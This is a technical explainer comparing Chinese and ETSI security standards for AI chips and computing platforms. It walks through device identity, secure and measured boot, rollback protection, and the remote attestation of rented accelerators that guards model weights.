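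If the levels follow the split in T/CSAC 024, as the identical headings suggest, the enhanced level includes the root key, the start-up check and the trusted execution environment. With levels, a customer could ask for an enhanced-level chip instead of listing eight separate clauses, and a maker could advertise the level.

The guide is not binding. The preface to another guide in the series, TC260's *General Principles* for the security of AI applications (2026), describes practice guides as technical documents related to standards, which the committee's secretariat issues to publicise standards and give guidance on using them.

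The Chinese document closest to ETSI's is the Standardization Administration of China's *Security framework for artificial intelligence computing platform* (GB/T 45958—2025), for which TC260 is also responsible. The "T" marks it as a recommended national standard, so it too is voluntary. China issued it on 1 August 2025, and it took effect on 1 February 2026.

The framework divides a platform's security functions among three layers: resources, scheduling and support for applications. It also covers management tasks, such as identity control, monitoring and audits, and sets out responsibilities for platform, data, model and application providers. ETSI wrote its specification for platform designers, whereas the Chinese framework also covers operation and maintenance. This matters for a rented server because a careless operator can make a well-designed platform insecure.

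Eight of the people named as drafters of the chip specification, T/CSAC 024, are also named as drafters of the framework, and Huawei is listed first among the framework's drafting organisations. But T/CSAC 024 cites the framework only in its bibliography, so a chip can conform to T/CSAC 024 and be used in a server that does not follow the framework.

The Chinese framework may also have the same origins as ETSI's work. The law firm Akin Gump's notice *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) reports that the committee published a draft for comment on 15 May 2023. ETSI had issued its study under almost the same title three months earlier. According to Akin Gump, the draft described the platform through security modules and service interfaces, which also make up ETSI's design.

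Voluntary standards can gain legal weight when a regulation refers to them. The World Internet Conference's *Global AI Standards Development Report* (2025) describes this as a growing practice and gives a Chinese example, a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content that supports a government regulation on the same subject. The three documents on chips and platforms do not have that status, but a procurement list that cited them could have a similar effect on manufacturers that sell to the state.

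### Related standards on hardware and trustworthiness

None of these documents has a title such as "trustworthy technical requirements for AI computing devices", and the main standards programmes mostly treat AI hardware and trustworthiness separately. On the hardware side, their documents chiefly cover performance and compatibility:

- MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the Chinese industry ministry's plan for AI standards, has categories for chips and for computing equipment. They cover matters such as instruction sets, interfaces, data formats, performance and energy efficiency.
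- The ministry's draft list of industry standards projects (2025), issued that March, has 46 AI projects, including ones on computing clusters and edge hardware. None is a trustworthiness standard for chips.
- CESA's list of 28 group standards (2026), from a Chinese electronics standards association, includes documents on large AI servers and the connections between accelerators. Their summaries describe architecture, protocols, power, cooling and reliable communication.
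- ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark*, a page from the UN telecommunications agency, lists benchmarks and energy measures. One item, on connecting accelerators, includes requirements for managing security.

ISO/IEC's technical report on computing devices, as noted earlier, is also a survey without requirements.

Work on trustworthiness, in contrast, usually concerns whole AI systems. In June 2026 IEEE, the engineers' association, approved a project to score AI systems and their components on qualities such as robustness, transparency and fairness. The criteria are general and do not specify what a chip must contain. Another IEEE project sets security requirements for hardware, but for personal computers that run AI.

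A Chinese standard on the trustworthiness of AI hardware would most likely come from a working group that the national AI subcommittee set up in August 2020. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* lists hardware among the areas where the group is meant to improve trustworthiness, along with datasets, algorithms and systems.

Buyers in China also have a separate group standard for confidential computing, the Global Computing Consortium's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods for confidential computing platform* (2025). The consortium published it on 17 October 2025, and it took effect the same day.

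### How the Chinese and European requirements compare

Some differences exist only because ETSI covers servers and their software as well as accelerators, but others would matter to anyone buying a server. In the table, "Annex A" refers to the checklist that ETSI took from its standard for household devices.

| Subject | T/CSAC 024, for chips | TS 104 033, for platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging ports | Mandatory: a way to close them, and authentication (5.2 a, c) | Mandatory: disabled after manufacture, and access control (5.1.2) |
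| Check at start-up | Recommended (5.3 e) | Mandatory, but for unspecified devices (5.1.3.1) |
| Check on updates | Mandatory (5.3 c) | Mandatory for updates sent over a network (Annex A) |
| Return to older firmware | Mandatory: refused (5.3 d) | No rule in clause 5 |
| Known vulnerabilities | Mandatory: none of high severity after six months (5.3 a) | Mandatory: timely security updates, with no fixed deadline (Annex A) |
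| Storage of keys | Mandatory: protected storage on the chip (5.4) | Mandatory: secure storage, location not specified (Annex A) |
| Encryption tied to one chip | Recommended (5.7 b) | Recommended (5.2.2) |
| Protection during computation | Recommended: hardware trusted execution environment (5.7 c) | Mandatory: isolated environments, which may rely on software (5.2.3) |
| Separation of tenants | No rule | Mandatory; hardware separation recommended (5.2.4) |
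| Side channels and fault injection | Recommended (5.1 c, d) | No rule in clause 5 |
| Hardware faults | Mandatory: detection of three kinds (5.6) | Mandatory: detection during training (5.2.5); wider health monitoring recommended (5.1.7) |

The Chinese rules are more precise than ETSI's about firmware. A tester can get a clear result by trying to install an old version or comparing the firmware with a list of known flaws. ETSI's rule is stricter for debugging ports because it requires them to be disabled, while the Chinese rules require only that they can be closed.

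A buyer could ask for conformity with both documents, since each has mandatory rules that the other lacks. The ETSI document requires tenant separation, while the Chinese specification requires rollback protection and sets the six-month deadline. But conformity with both would not guarantee a start-up check on the accelerator, because the Chinese specification only recommends the check and ETSI's secure boot rule may apply only to the host.

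Neither document requires an accelerator to have a root key, an identity certificate or memory that its host cannot read. A customer who needs to keep a model secret from the cloud provider would have to specify all three in the contract.

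## Device identity, roots of trust and checked start-up

Most of the stronger protections for an accelerator depend on a root key and identity certificate, which both specifications leave optional. Chips that have them receive them at manufacture. When such a chip powers on, it first runs code that nobody can change. That code checks or records the next piece of code, which does the same for the one after it. The chain starts with the chip's root of trust, which no earlier component can check.

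### A secret and an identity for each chip

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a specification from an industry standards body, calls the root key the unique device secret (UDS). Different chips must have unrelated secrets. While a debugging port is open, any attempt to read the secret must fail or return an unrelated value.

The CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, describes the installation of such a secret in its specification for Caliptra 2.0. Caliptra is a root of trust that makers can build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. The procedure runs as follows:

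1. The chip generates a 512-bit random number, or the maker's own secure equipment supplies one.
2. Factory equipment burns the number into fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. The fuses hold it in scrambled form.
3. At power-on, the hardware unscrambles the number, derives a pair of keys from it and erases the unscrambled copy. Software can ask for a signature but cannot read the private key.
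4. The chip sends out its public key, and the maker signs a certificate for it.

The key that unscrambles the number is part of the circuit design, so all chips of the same type share it. An attacker can extract the key by cutting open one chip, and CHIPS Alliance expects it to lose all its protective value within several quarters. The fuses therefore need enough shielding that reading them directly would destroy the chip.

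A thief who copies a chip's secret at the factory can impersonate the chip for as long as it is in service, because the identity from the maker is permanent. Caliptra lets an owner reduce this risk by burning up to 32 bytes of fresh random data into the chip on arrival. The chip then derives a second identity from the factory secret and the new data, and the thief cannot reproduce this identity. The owner must still make sure that the chip it registers then is the real one. On a rented server the owner is the cloud provider, so this step does little for a tenant who distrusts the provider.

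### Secure boot

Secure boot runs only code that has passed a check. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the sequence for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. A small security processor inside the GPU starts from read-only memory when the power comes on, independently of the host. The driver on the host then gives it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the GPU's main management firmware.

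A signature check gives no protection if the attacker can choose the public key, because they could alter the firmware, sign it with their own private key and supply the matching public key. Caliptra therefore keeps a hash of the maker's public keys in fuses. The start-up code hashes the keys that arrive with the firmware and stops if the result differs. It then checks that the maker has not revoked the key in use, verifies the signature on a table of contents, and compares the hash of each piece of firmware with its entry in the table.

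Caliptra also requires a signature from the chip's owner. If the owner has burned a hash of its own public keys into the fuses, the maker cannot install an update without the owner's approval. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a check for NVIDIA's signature only.

### Measured boot and the hash chain

In measured boot, the chip hashes each piece of code before running it and stores the result, called a measurement. This does not block any code from running, so it is useful only if someone later compares the measurements with reference values, which usually requires the chip to report them to a remote party.

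Suppose the company's rented accelerators should run firmware version 5, but the operator installs version 4, which has a known flaw and a valid signature. Without rollback protection, secure boot accepts the older version. However, its measurement doesn't match the reference value for version 5, so the company can detect the substitution and keep its model off the machine.

| Firmware | Secure boot | Measured boot |
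|---|---|---|
| Current version | Runs it | Measurement matches |
| Older version with a valid signature | Runs it, unless the chip has rollback protection | Measurement does not match |
| Altered version | Refuses it | Measurement does not match, if the chip has no secure boot and runs the code |
| Current version with an undiscovered flaw | Runs it | Measurement matches |

ETSI requires secure boot but covers measured boot only in an informative annex. A server can therefore conform without keeping a record that would reveal the older version.

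A chip could store every measurement separately, but it would need a lot of protected memory. Instead, it combines them in a register, a small store inside the chip, using this rule:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here m is the new measurement, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can change the register only by adding a measurement with this rule, not by writing a value of its choice.

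A toy version with three-digit numbers shows how a change spreads. In place of a real hash, each update multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000. Changing one byte in stage 2 of the firmware changes that stage's measurement from 087 to 530.

| Stage | Original measurement | Original register | Measurement after the change | Register after the change |
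|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 087 | 859 | 530 | 302 |
| 3 | 655 | 284 | 655 | 017 |

Stage 3 is identical in both cases, but the register holds a different value after it. An attacker could easily calculate an extra measurement that brings the register back to 284 under this toy rule, but nobody can do this in practice with a real hash such as SHA-384, which produces 384 bits.

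Caliptra has 32 of these registers. For its own firmware, it keeps both the current measurement and a cumulative one that includes every update since the last full restart. Suppose two chips now run version C, but one updated directly from version A and the other first ran version B, which turned out to have a serious flaw. Their current measurements are the same, but their cumulative ones differ. A log lists the steps, so a verifier can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the register. The log needs no protection, because a false log would not reproduce the register's value.

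### Keys that depend on the code

Measurements in a register are useful to a distant party only if the component that reads and signs them is honest. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method from the Trusted Computing Group, reduces this dependence by making the chip's keys depend on the code it runs. At power-on, the engine hashes the first piece of code that will run after it and combines this hash with the unique device secret. The result is called the compound device identifier (CDI). Makers can choose either of two formulas:

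CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, and it protects the device secret better than the plain hash does. FMC originally stood for "first mutable code", meaning the first code that somebody could change. The group now calls it "first measured code" because in some devices this code is permanent. Before the engine hands control to the FMC, it blocks access to the device secret and erases any traces of it from memory. The FMC receives only the CDI.

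Later stages can repeat the calculation. With three stages and HMAC, the secrets are:

- S1 = HMAC(UDS, H(stage 1))
- S2 = HMAC(S1, H(stage 2))
- S3 = HMAC(S2, H(stage 3))

If an attacker changes one byte of stage 2, S1 stays the same, but S2, S3 and all keys derived from them change completely. Stage 1 passes on S2 but not S1, so the altered code cannot calculate the original S2 and therefore cannot sign with the original code's key.

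Caliptra works this way, and also mixes in whether debugging is unlocked and whose keys the owner has installed. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, that chip similarly combines a secret in its fuses with firmware measurements to derive the key that signs its reports.

Stremlau points out in *Protecting IoT Ecosystems and AI Leveraging TCG Standards* that if a flaw leaks one of the secrets, patching the faulty code automatically gives the device new keys. This works only if the leak came from the patched stage or a later one. A patch to stage 2 would not help if S1 had leaked, because the attacker could use S1 to calculate the new S2.

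Because the keys change automatically, a legitimate update also makes data locked to the old keys inaccessible. That data could include the key to a customer's encrypted model. Caliptra can predict some of the keys that will exist after the next restart, so software can lock the data to the new keys in advance.

### Rollback protection

A chip needs a lasting record of which firmware releases are too old, so that it can refuse them even if their signatures are valid. In Caliptra, each release includes a security version number, and a counter in the fuses stores the lowest acceptable number. The chip refuses any release with a lower number. The counter can only go up because nobody can reset a fuse.

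Several firmware releases can share the same security version number. Suppose versions 3 and 4 both have security number 7, and version 5, which fixes a serious flaw, has number 8. While the counter is at 7, an operator can switch among all three versions, which is useful if an update causes trouble. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip accepts only version 5 or a later release. The fuses may have room for only 64 steps, so makers have to raise the security number sparingly.

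Even after the patch is installed, an attacker can therefore still bring back version 4 until somebody raises the counter. A maker can also use another fuse to switch off rollback protection permanently, for example because a separate chip on the circuit board handles it. Caliptra includes this setting in its measurements, so a verifier can detect whether the protection is off. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that the confidential computing mode of NVIDIA's accelerators is meant to resist.

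### Why the host and the accelerator each need a root of trust

When a server starts, the host checks its own boot loader, operating system and drivers against certificates stored on the motherboard. By then, the accelerator's security processor has already started from its own read-only memory, and the host has not checked what code it ran. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that trust at this point rests only on the assumption that the hardware makers did their work properly, and that the host needs signed reports from the devices to check further.

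An accelerator has to verify its own firmware because attacks can also come from the host. On Hopper accelerators, the driver places the GPU's firmware in ordinary system memory, where a hostile operator could change it before the GPU loads it. Gu and colleagues also consider an adversary who replaces firmware through the baseboard management controller, or who removes an accelerator and later reattaches it.

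An accelerator's root of trust cannot check the host. A compromised host operating system can read model weights before they reach the accelerator, even if the accelerator started correctly.

Other parts of an AI system need the same treatment. NVIDIA's documentation for its GB200 system describes a switch tray, which connects accelerators but contains none. The tray has five roots of trust: one for the management controller, one for a programmable chip, one for the host processor's start-up firmware, and one for each of two switch chips. A sixth device, a Trusted Platform Module, measures the operating system's boot loaders and some of the start-up settings.

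### A separate chip or a built-in root

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, usually a separate chip on the motherboard, that stores measurements and private keys. Stremlau puts its price at about a dollar and says that more than a billion devices contain one. The international standard for TPMs, ISO/IEC 11889, does not define any particular strength or level of assurance, according to *Information technology — Trusted platform module library*, ISO's page on the third edition now in development. A buyer therefore cannot tell from conformance alone how hard a TPM is to break.

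A TPM records the measurements that the host sends it, so its record is only as reliable as the first code that measures. A security chip separate from the processor also depends on wires that an attacker can reach. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled person with physical access can defeat such a chip by inserting a device between it and the memory that holds the firmware. The device could send the chip a clean copy of the firmware while the processor loads an altered one.

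A root of trust inside the accelerator has no such exposed wires, so an attacker would need much better equipment to interfere with it. Caliptra, one such root of trust, occupies only about a quarter of a square millimetre and derives its keys in under 200 milliseconds. In the Microsoft article *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) counts about 1.6 million logic gates in the complete version, most of them for cryptography and key storage. The drawback is that replacing a faulty root of trust means replacing the accelerator.

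Current products combine external and built-in roots of trust. On H100 systems with an external security chip, both that chip and the GPU's read-only code check the firmware of the GPU's security processor. The built-in root matters more for an AI server because a TPM on the motherboard cannot detect what happens inside the accelerator.

### Closed and open designs

NVIDIA publishes some of the software around its root of trust, but most of the design is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, talks and the behaviour of the driver. Their sources conflicted on which of two processors inside the GPU produces the signed reports. The researchers concluded that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are in the part of the chip that users must trust anyway. But customers cannot examine the code on either processor.

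AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 as an open alternative whose circuit design and firmware anyone can read. The security company NCC Group (2023) assessed it for Microsoft, well before version 2.0 added major parts. The 2025 specification lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products. It names no NVIDIA product, and the documents on Hopper and Blackwell describe NVIDIA's own design.

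OpenTitan is an open design for a separate security chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the first chips are on sale in Chromebooks, and Google expected to deploy them in its data centres later in 2026. Their secure boot supports a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. This matters for code that nobody can change after manufacture, because a large quantum computer could forge signatures made with the older RSA method. NVIDIA's accelerators use RSA, according to the Linux documentation.

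Openness also lets outsiders repeat security tests. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes physical attacks on production chips, including attempts to disturb them with lasers. The tools for many such tests are public. However, a published design does not show that a particular chip follows it. Caliptra's specification leaves the physical layout and the security of the manufacturing process to each chipmaker.

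### What a correct start leaves open

The reference value for a flawed firmware release is the measurement of that release, so the flaw will never cause a mismatch. If an attacker exploits the flaw after start-up, the register does not change, because the chip measured the code before it ran. A company that finds all eight of its accelerators running the right firmware has learned only that they started as the maker intended.

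Nothing checks the root of trust, because the engine that performs the DICE calculation does not measure itself. Some makers can update this engine. According to the Trusted Computing Group, such an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, and users must trust the process that protects the engine. The maker may also know each chip's unique secret, depending on how the secret was installed. Even without the secrets, the maker could certify a key that belongs to a software imitation of a chip, and a customer who checked that identity would find nothing wrong.

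## Remote attestation and what it proves

A company that rents accelerators receives their measurements through a server that the provider controls, and a dishonest provider could replace the measurements. In remote attestation, the chip signs the measurements, so the company can detect any such change and decide whether to send the machine a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model.

### One attestation from challenge to decision

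*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) defines the roles involved and provides a common vocabulary, but leaves message formats to other specifications. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

| Role | What it does | In the company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed claims about itself, called evidence | The rented server and its accelerators |
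| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service run by the chip's maker, another firm or the company |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The company's key server, which holds the key to the encrypted model |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known good measurements | The chip's maker |

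One of the RFC's examples is a service that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only to devices that pass attestation. The company could protect its trillion-weight model in the same way:

1. The key server generates an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the rented server.
2. The accelerator puts the nonce and its firmware measurements into a report and signs it with its private attestation key.
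3. The verifier checks the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the maker's root key, and asks whether the maker has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the report, confirms that the nonce is the right one, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier applies its policy, which might reject any chip with debugging switched on, and signs a result.
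6. The key server applies the company's own policy, for example that the firmware must be version 5 or later. It then releases the model's key or refuses.

The nonce prevents the operator from replaying a report that the accelerator signed before someone altered its firmware. According to Intel (2026), nonces for NVIDIA's accelerators are 32 bytes long, so there are 2^256 possible values. An operator with a trillion stored reports would have about a 1 in 10^65 chance of holding one with the right nonce.

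A signed timestamp could also show that a report is recent, but it requires a trustworthy clock, which many trusted execution environments lack. In a third method, a central service sends all parties a new identifier at intervals. This avoids a separate challenge for every report, but a report counts as fresh for the whole interval.

The RFC also describes two routes for the messages. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester obtains a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. The passport model saves work when many parties need the same result, but the result becomes less reliable as it ages.

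### How a host authenticates an accelerator

Before sending any data to an accelerator, the host needs to identify the device at the other end of the PCIe connection. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) from DMTF, an industry association for computer management standards, defines a common set of messages for this. ISO/IEC has also published the protocol as an international standard, *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

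NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its network devices support. In an exchange, the host first asks which protocol version, functions and algorithms the device supports. It then requests the device's certificates. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the host next sends a challenge that the device must sign with the matching private key. Finally, the host requests the measurements.

On NVIDIA's H100, the driver in the customer's protected virtual machine sends attestation requests, and a management processor on the GPU answers them. Gu and colleagues found that the two sides also agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Without such keys, an operator could let the genuine GPU answer the attestation request and then divert the data sent afterward.

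DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) includes quantum-resistant signature methods, but these help only devices that implement them. NVIDIA's list, last updated in December 2025, specifies SPDM 1.1 with elliptic-curve signatures, which are not quantum-resistant.

### NVIDIA's attestation service

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service is a verifier that NVIDIA runs in its own cloud. It checks evidence from GPUs and returns a signed token with the result. NVIDIA also certifies the chips and publishes the reference values, so a customer who uses the service relies on one company as endorser, reference value provider and verifier.

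Gu and colleagues traced the checks on an H100, using a verifier inside the customer's virtual machine. Two of the five certificates in the certificate chain come from the GPU, and the other three, including NVIDIA's root certificate, come from the driver. The verifier replaces this root with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching false chain.

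The signed report contains 64 measurement records and the version numbers of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these version numbers to download the matching files of reference values from NVIDIA. It checks the files' own signatures and certificates before comparing the measurements with the reference values.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the resulting token contains an overall pass or fail result, the firmware versions, the state of each certificate chain, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The overall result is the easiest to use, but the details let customers apply stricter rules.

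NVIDIA says the service runs in an attested enclave, a protected environment that can produce evidence about itself. The RFC suggests that a cautious relying party ask a verifier for such evidence before accepting the verifier's results. NVIDIA collects the IP address of each request and each GPU's unique identity, so it can learn where particular GPUs are in use.

### From a valid report to a safe workload

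If the report passes verification, the company can conclude that its workload is safe only if five premises are also true. Any of them can be false even if every signature is valid. Even if all five are true, a bug in the company's own program could still leak the weights.

### The signing key never left the chip

Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that attestation, unlike secure boot, needs a private key that stays secret in the chip. Anyone who obtains the key can sign any measurements together with any nonce, without using the chip.

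Researchers with physical access to Intel processors have extracted their attestation keys. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. These were host processor keys, but customers rely on the host's report to verify the virtual machine that checks the GPU, so a forged host report can be enough to deceive them. Keys can also leak from the factory if the maker generates them outside the chip and copies them in.

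The main remedy for a stolen key is revocation. In a sample token that Intel published for two Blackwell accelerators, the device certificates expire at the end of the year 9999, so in practice only revocation can retire them. But someone first has to discover the theft and identify the chip the key came from. NVIDIA could look for one chip identity in use at two addresses, although a careful thief would keep the original chip offline.

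A firmware update can help if a thief has only the attestation key. On the H100, that key depends on the firmware, and NVIDIA's verifier checks that the firmware identity in the key's certificate matches the report, so a thief with an old key should be unable to impersonate newer firmware. An update does not help if the thief has the permanent identity key from the chip's fuses, because that key can certify new attestation keys.

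### The maker certified only genuine devices

When a chip generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave the chip, but the public key must still be sent to the system that issues certificates. An attacker who replaces it in transit with their own public key gets a valid certificate for their key. A dishonest employee with access to the certification system could also obtain such a certificate.

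The verifier cannot detect this, because every certificate in the chain is valid. The remedy is to trust fewer devices. A company that buys accelerators can record their public keys on delivery and accept only those keys, or issue its own certificates for the devices. This blocks impostors certified later, but not any already in the delivery. Birkholz and colleagues note that it also excludes genuine devices held by other people, who have more opportunity to attack them physically.

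A company that rents accelerators has to get its list of devices from the provider. The company could use the list to notice if an accelerator changed between sessions, but the list would not show that the original was genuine.

### The reference values describe good firmware

Flawed firmware can pass the check because it matches the reference values for its own version. This is true even after NVIDIA has fixed the flaw in a later version, because the verifier selects the reference file using the version number in the accelerator's report. For example, if the operator installs version 4, which has a known flaw, the verifier downloads the reference values for version 4, and they match. The check fails only if NVIDIA has revoked the certificate on that file or if a policy sets a higher minimum version. The company therefore has to follow security notices and raise its minimum version after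 each important fix.

More detailed attestation results would make it easier for a customer's policy to accept some known flaws and refuse others. In a format that engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA drafted for Microsoft's Azure cloud, the part about the host processor includes the status of its firmware and the numbers of any relevant Intel security notices (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*).

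Customers also need to know what each measurement covers, because a change to an unmeasured component cannot cause a mismatch. What a measurement covers can be unclear even to specialists, as shown by a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

### The report is fresh and comes from the machine in use

A nonce prevents a server from reusing an old report, but not from relaying a new one from another server. Suppose the operator has server A, which runs altered software, and server B, which runs unaltered software. When the company challenges A, A forwards the nonce to B, B signs a correct report about itself, and A returns that report to the company. The report passes every check even though it describes B instead of A.

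The usual remedy is to bind the report to a key. The protected virtual machine creates a new key pair, and the host processor puts a hash of the public key in its signed report. The company then encrypts the model's key with that public key. If A relays B's report, A receives a message that only B can decrypt. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a temporary key for this purpose.

Two other designs address the same problem:

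- *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the evidence to the current network connection. It notes that attackers who steal reusable credentials can defeat some earlier designs.
- *PRA-TLS* (2026) has one protected program encrypt the nonce and another decrypt it, using a key that each derives from the machine it runs on. If the programs are on different machines, their keys differ and decryption fails.

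These methods identify the machine but not its location. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an operator could run a correctly attested workload where it can physically attack the hardware. Their solution combines the host processor's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud provider has certified. Some measurements appear in both reports, so a verifier can check that both describe the same machine. The researchers built this design with Intel processors on Google Cloud. AMD's equivalent technology lacks some of the measurements the design needs.

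The solution treats the data centre as a trusted third party, on the grounds that the provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. It would suit a bank's customer who wants to know that the bank's service runs in a reputable cloud. It is much less useful to the company in the example, whose possible adversary is the cloud provider.

### The state has not changed since

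Attestation describes a machine at one moment. The nonce shows that the report was signed recently, but the information in it can still be old, because the accelerator may have measured its firmware at start-up weeks earlier.

One remedy is to repeat the check. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of machines that each produce new evidence about every 72 minutes. Repeating the check can reveal that someone has restarted an accelerator with different firmware, replaced it, or left it in service after the maker revoked its certificate. It cannot reveal an attack on the running program, because such an attack leaves the start-up measurements unchanged.

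A 72-minute interval between checks also leaves enough time to steal a model. At 10 gigabits per second, copying 1 TB of weights takes about 13 minutes, so an intruder who got in just after a check could copy them five times before the next one. If that check fails, the company can stop sending further secrets, but it cannot recover the weights already taken.

The draft by Kostal and colleagues therefore assumes that the hardware stays fixed after the machine is set up. While running, the system must block changes such as adding a GPU, and any permitted change requires a complete new attestation. The attestation result then stays valid for longer, if something on the machine enforces the rule.

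### Verifying without the maker

A customer can rely less on NVIDIA by using a different verifier, such as Intel's Trust Authority. By default, Trust Authority checks only the host processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Intel can instead run a local GPU verifier, but that verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA offers customers a similar local verifier, as well as Trust Outpost, a larger system that they run on their own premises.

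| Verifier | Who compares the GPU's measurements | Where the reference values and certificate status come from |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's cloud service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA's local verifier | The customer | NVIDIA, over the network |
| Trust Outpost | The customer | NVIDIA, with copies stored on site |
| Intel Trust Authority, default | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Intel Trust Authority, local verifier | Intel | NVIDIA |

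NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether the local verifier needs a network connection. *Integration Options* describes it as having "zero network dependencies after setup" and recommends it for isolated networks, but *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows it using two of NVIDIA's cloud services. For sites without an outside connection, *Customer-Managed Attestation* suggests Trust Outpost, which requires an agreement with NVIDIA. A site that relies on stored verification data may continue to accept a certificate after NVIDIA has revoked it.

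If the verifier runs inside the rented virtual machine, an operator who alters that machine can make the verifier report success. The company then has to check the host processor's report on the virtual machine before it can trust the verifier's report on the GPU.

Customers would not need the maker's reference values if they could compile the firmware's source code and get exactly the same file as the maker. They could then calculate the expected measurement themselves and examine what the code does. Rezabek and colleagues explain that this requires open source code, which cloud providers have not always published. Microsoft's Azure, for example, used to run a closed-source layer of software between the customer's virtual machine and the hypervisor. Most of the firmware behind NVIDIA's confidential computing is also closed-source.

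A transparency log would address a narrower risk, that a maker signs a malicious version of its firmware for one customer's machines. The log is a public list of firmware hashes. Its operator can add entries but cannot change existing ones unnoticed. It can use the same kind of hash tree that ETSI suggests for AI logs. If customers accept only logged releases, the maker cannot use a malicious version without its hash appearing in the log. A dishonest operator could still show different lists to different customers, so outsiders also have to compare copies of the tree's root hash.

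NVIDIA's public reference-value service could support part of this. An IETF wiki page explains how anyone can list and download the service's files for GPUs, network cards and switches. Researchers could archive these files and look for unexplained changes. But NVIDIA controls the service, and a customer cannot tell from a downloaded file alone whether others received the same one.

Even with open firmware and a log, customers still depend on the maker to certify only real chips that measure their code correctly.

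### From one chip to a cluster

The company needs evidence about all eight accelerators and the host, and reason to believe they are all in the same server. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which one component collects evidence from the others and reports on the whole. In the network with 72-minute checks, the host processor does this by including the GPUs' evidence in its own signed report. That report's field for such data holds only 64 bytes, so a long GPU report must be included as a hash.

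Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall result with details for each. The draft by Kostal and colleagues is stricter, requiring that the relying party release secrets only if every component passes and the verifier has established that the components belong together. However, the draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. The company's model cannot run under that assumption because it is split across eight accelerators that exchange intermediate results.

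According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell systems encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs, but Gu and colleagues report that the multi-GPU mode for the older H100 does not. A customer therefore needs to check the GPUs' generation and mode as well as the overall attestation result.

The switches that connect the accelerators need attestation too. NVIDIA added their certificates to its revocation service in August 2024, a year after it added the H100's. A GPU's token can list the GPU's physical connections to the switches, which helps a verifier confirm that the devices it has checked are the ones connected to each other.

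In a cluster of 1,250 such servers, with 10,000 accelerators, it would be impractical for every server to check every other directly, since that would take about 1.56 million checks. With the passport model, the verifier examines each server once, and the servers then show each other their signed results.

A rule that every accelerator must pass attestation before work starts is also harder to satisfy at this scale. Suppose each accelerator has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt, with failures caused only by independent faults such as timeouts. All eight accelerators in a server would pass at the first attempt 99.2 per cent of the time, but the chance that all 10,000 would is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The operator therefore needs to be able to retry failed checks and start work without the machines that still fail.

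Large clusters also depend on the verifier being available. By default, Intel issues no result for a server with GPUs if NVIDIA's service is down, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. After a power failure, thousands of machines may need new results at once. Accepting stored results would let work resume sooner, but they would describe the machines as they were before the restart.

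## Protecting and separating workloads while the chip computes

Once the rented server passes attestation, the company's key server releases the key, and software on the rented server decrypts the model. From then on, disk and network encryption no longer protects the weights, and customers' questions, the answers and the model's intermediate results are just as exposed.

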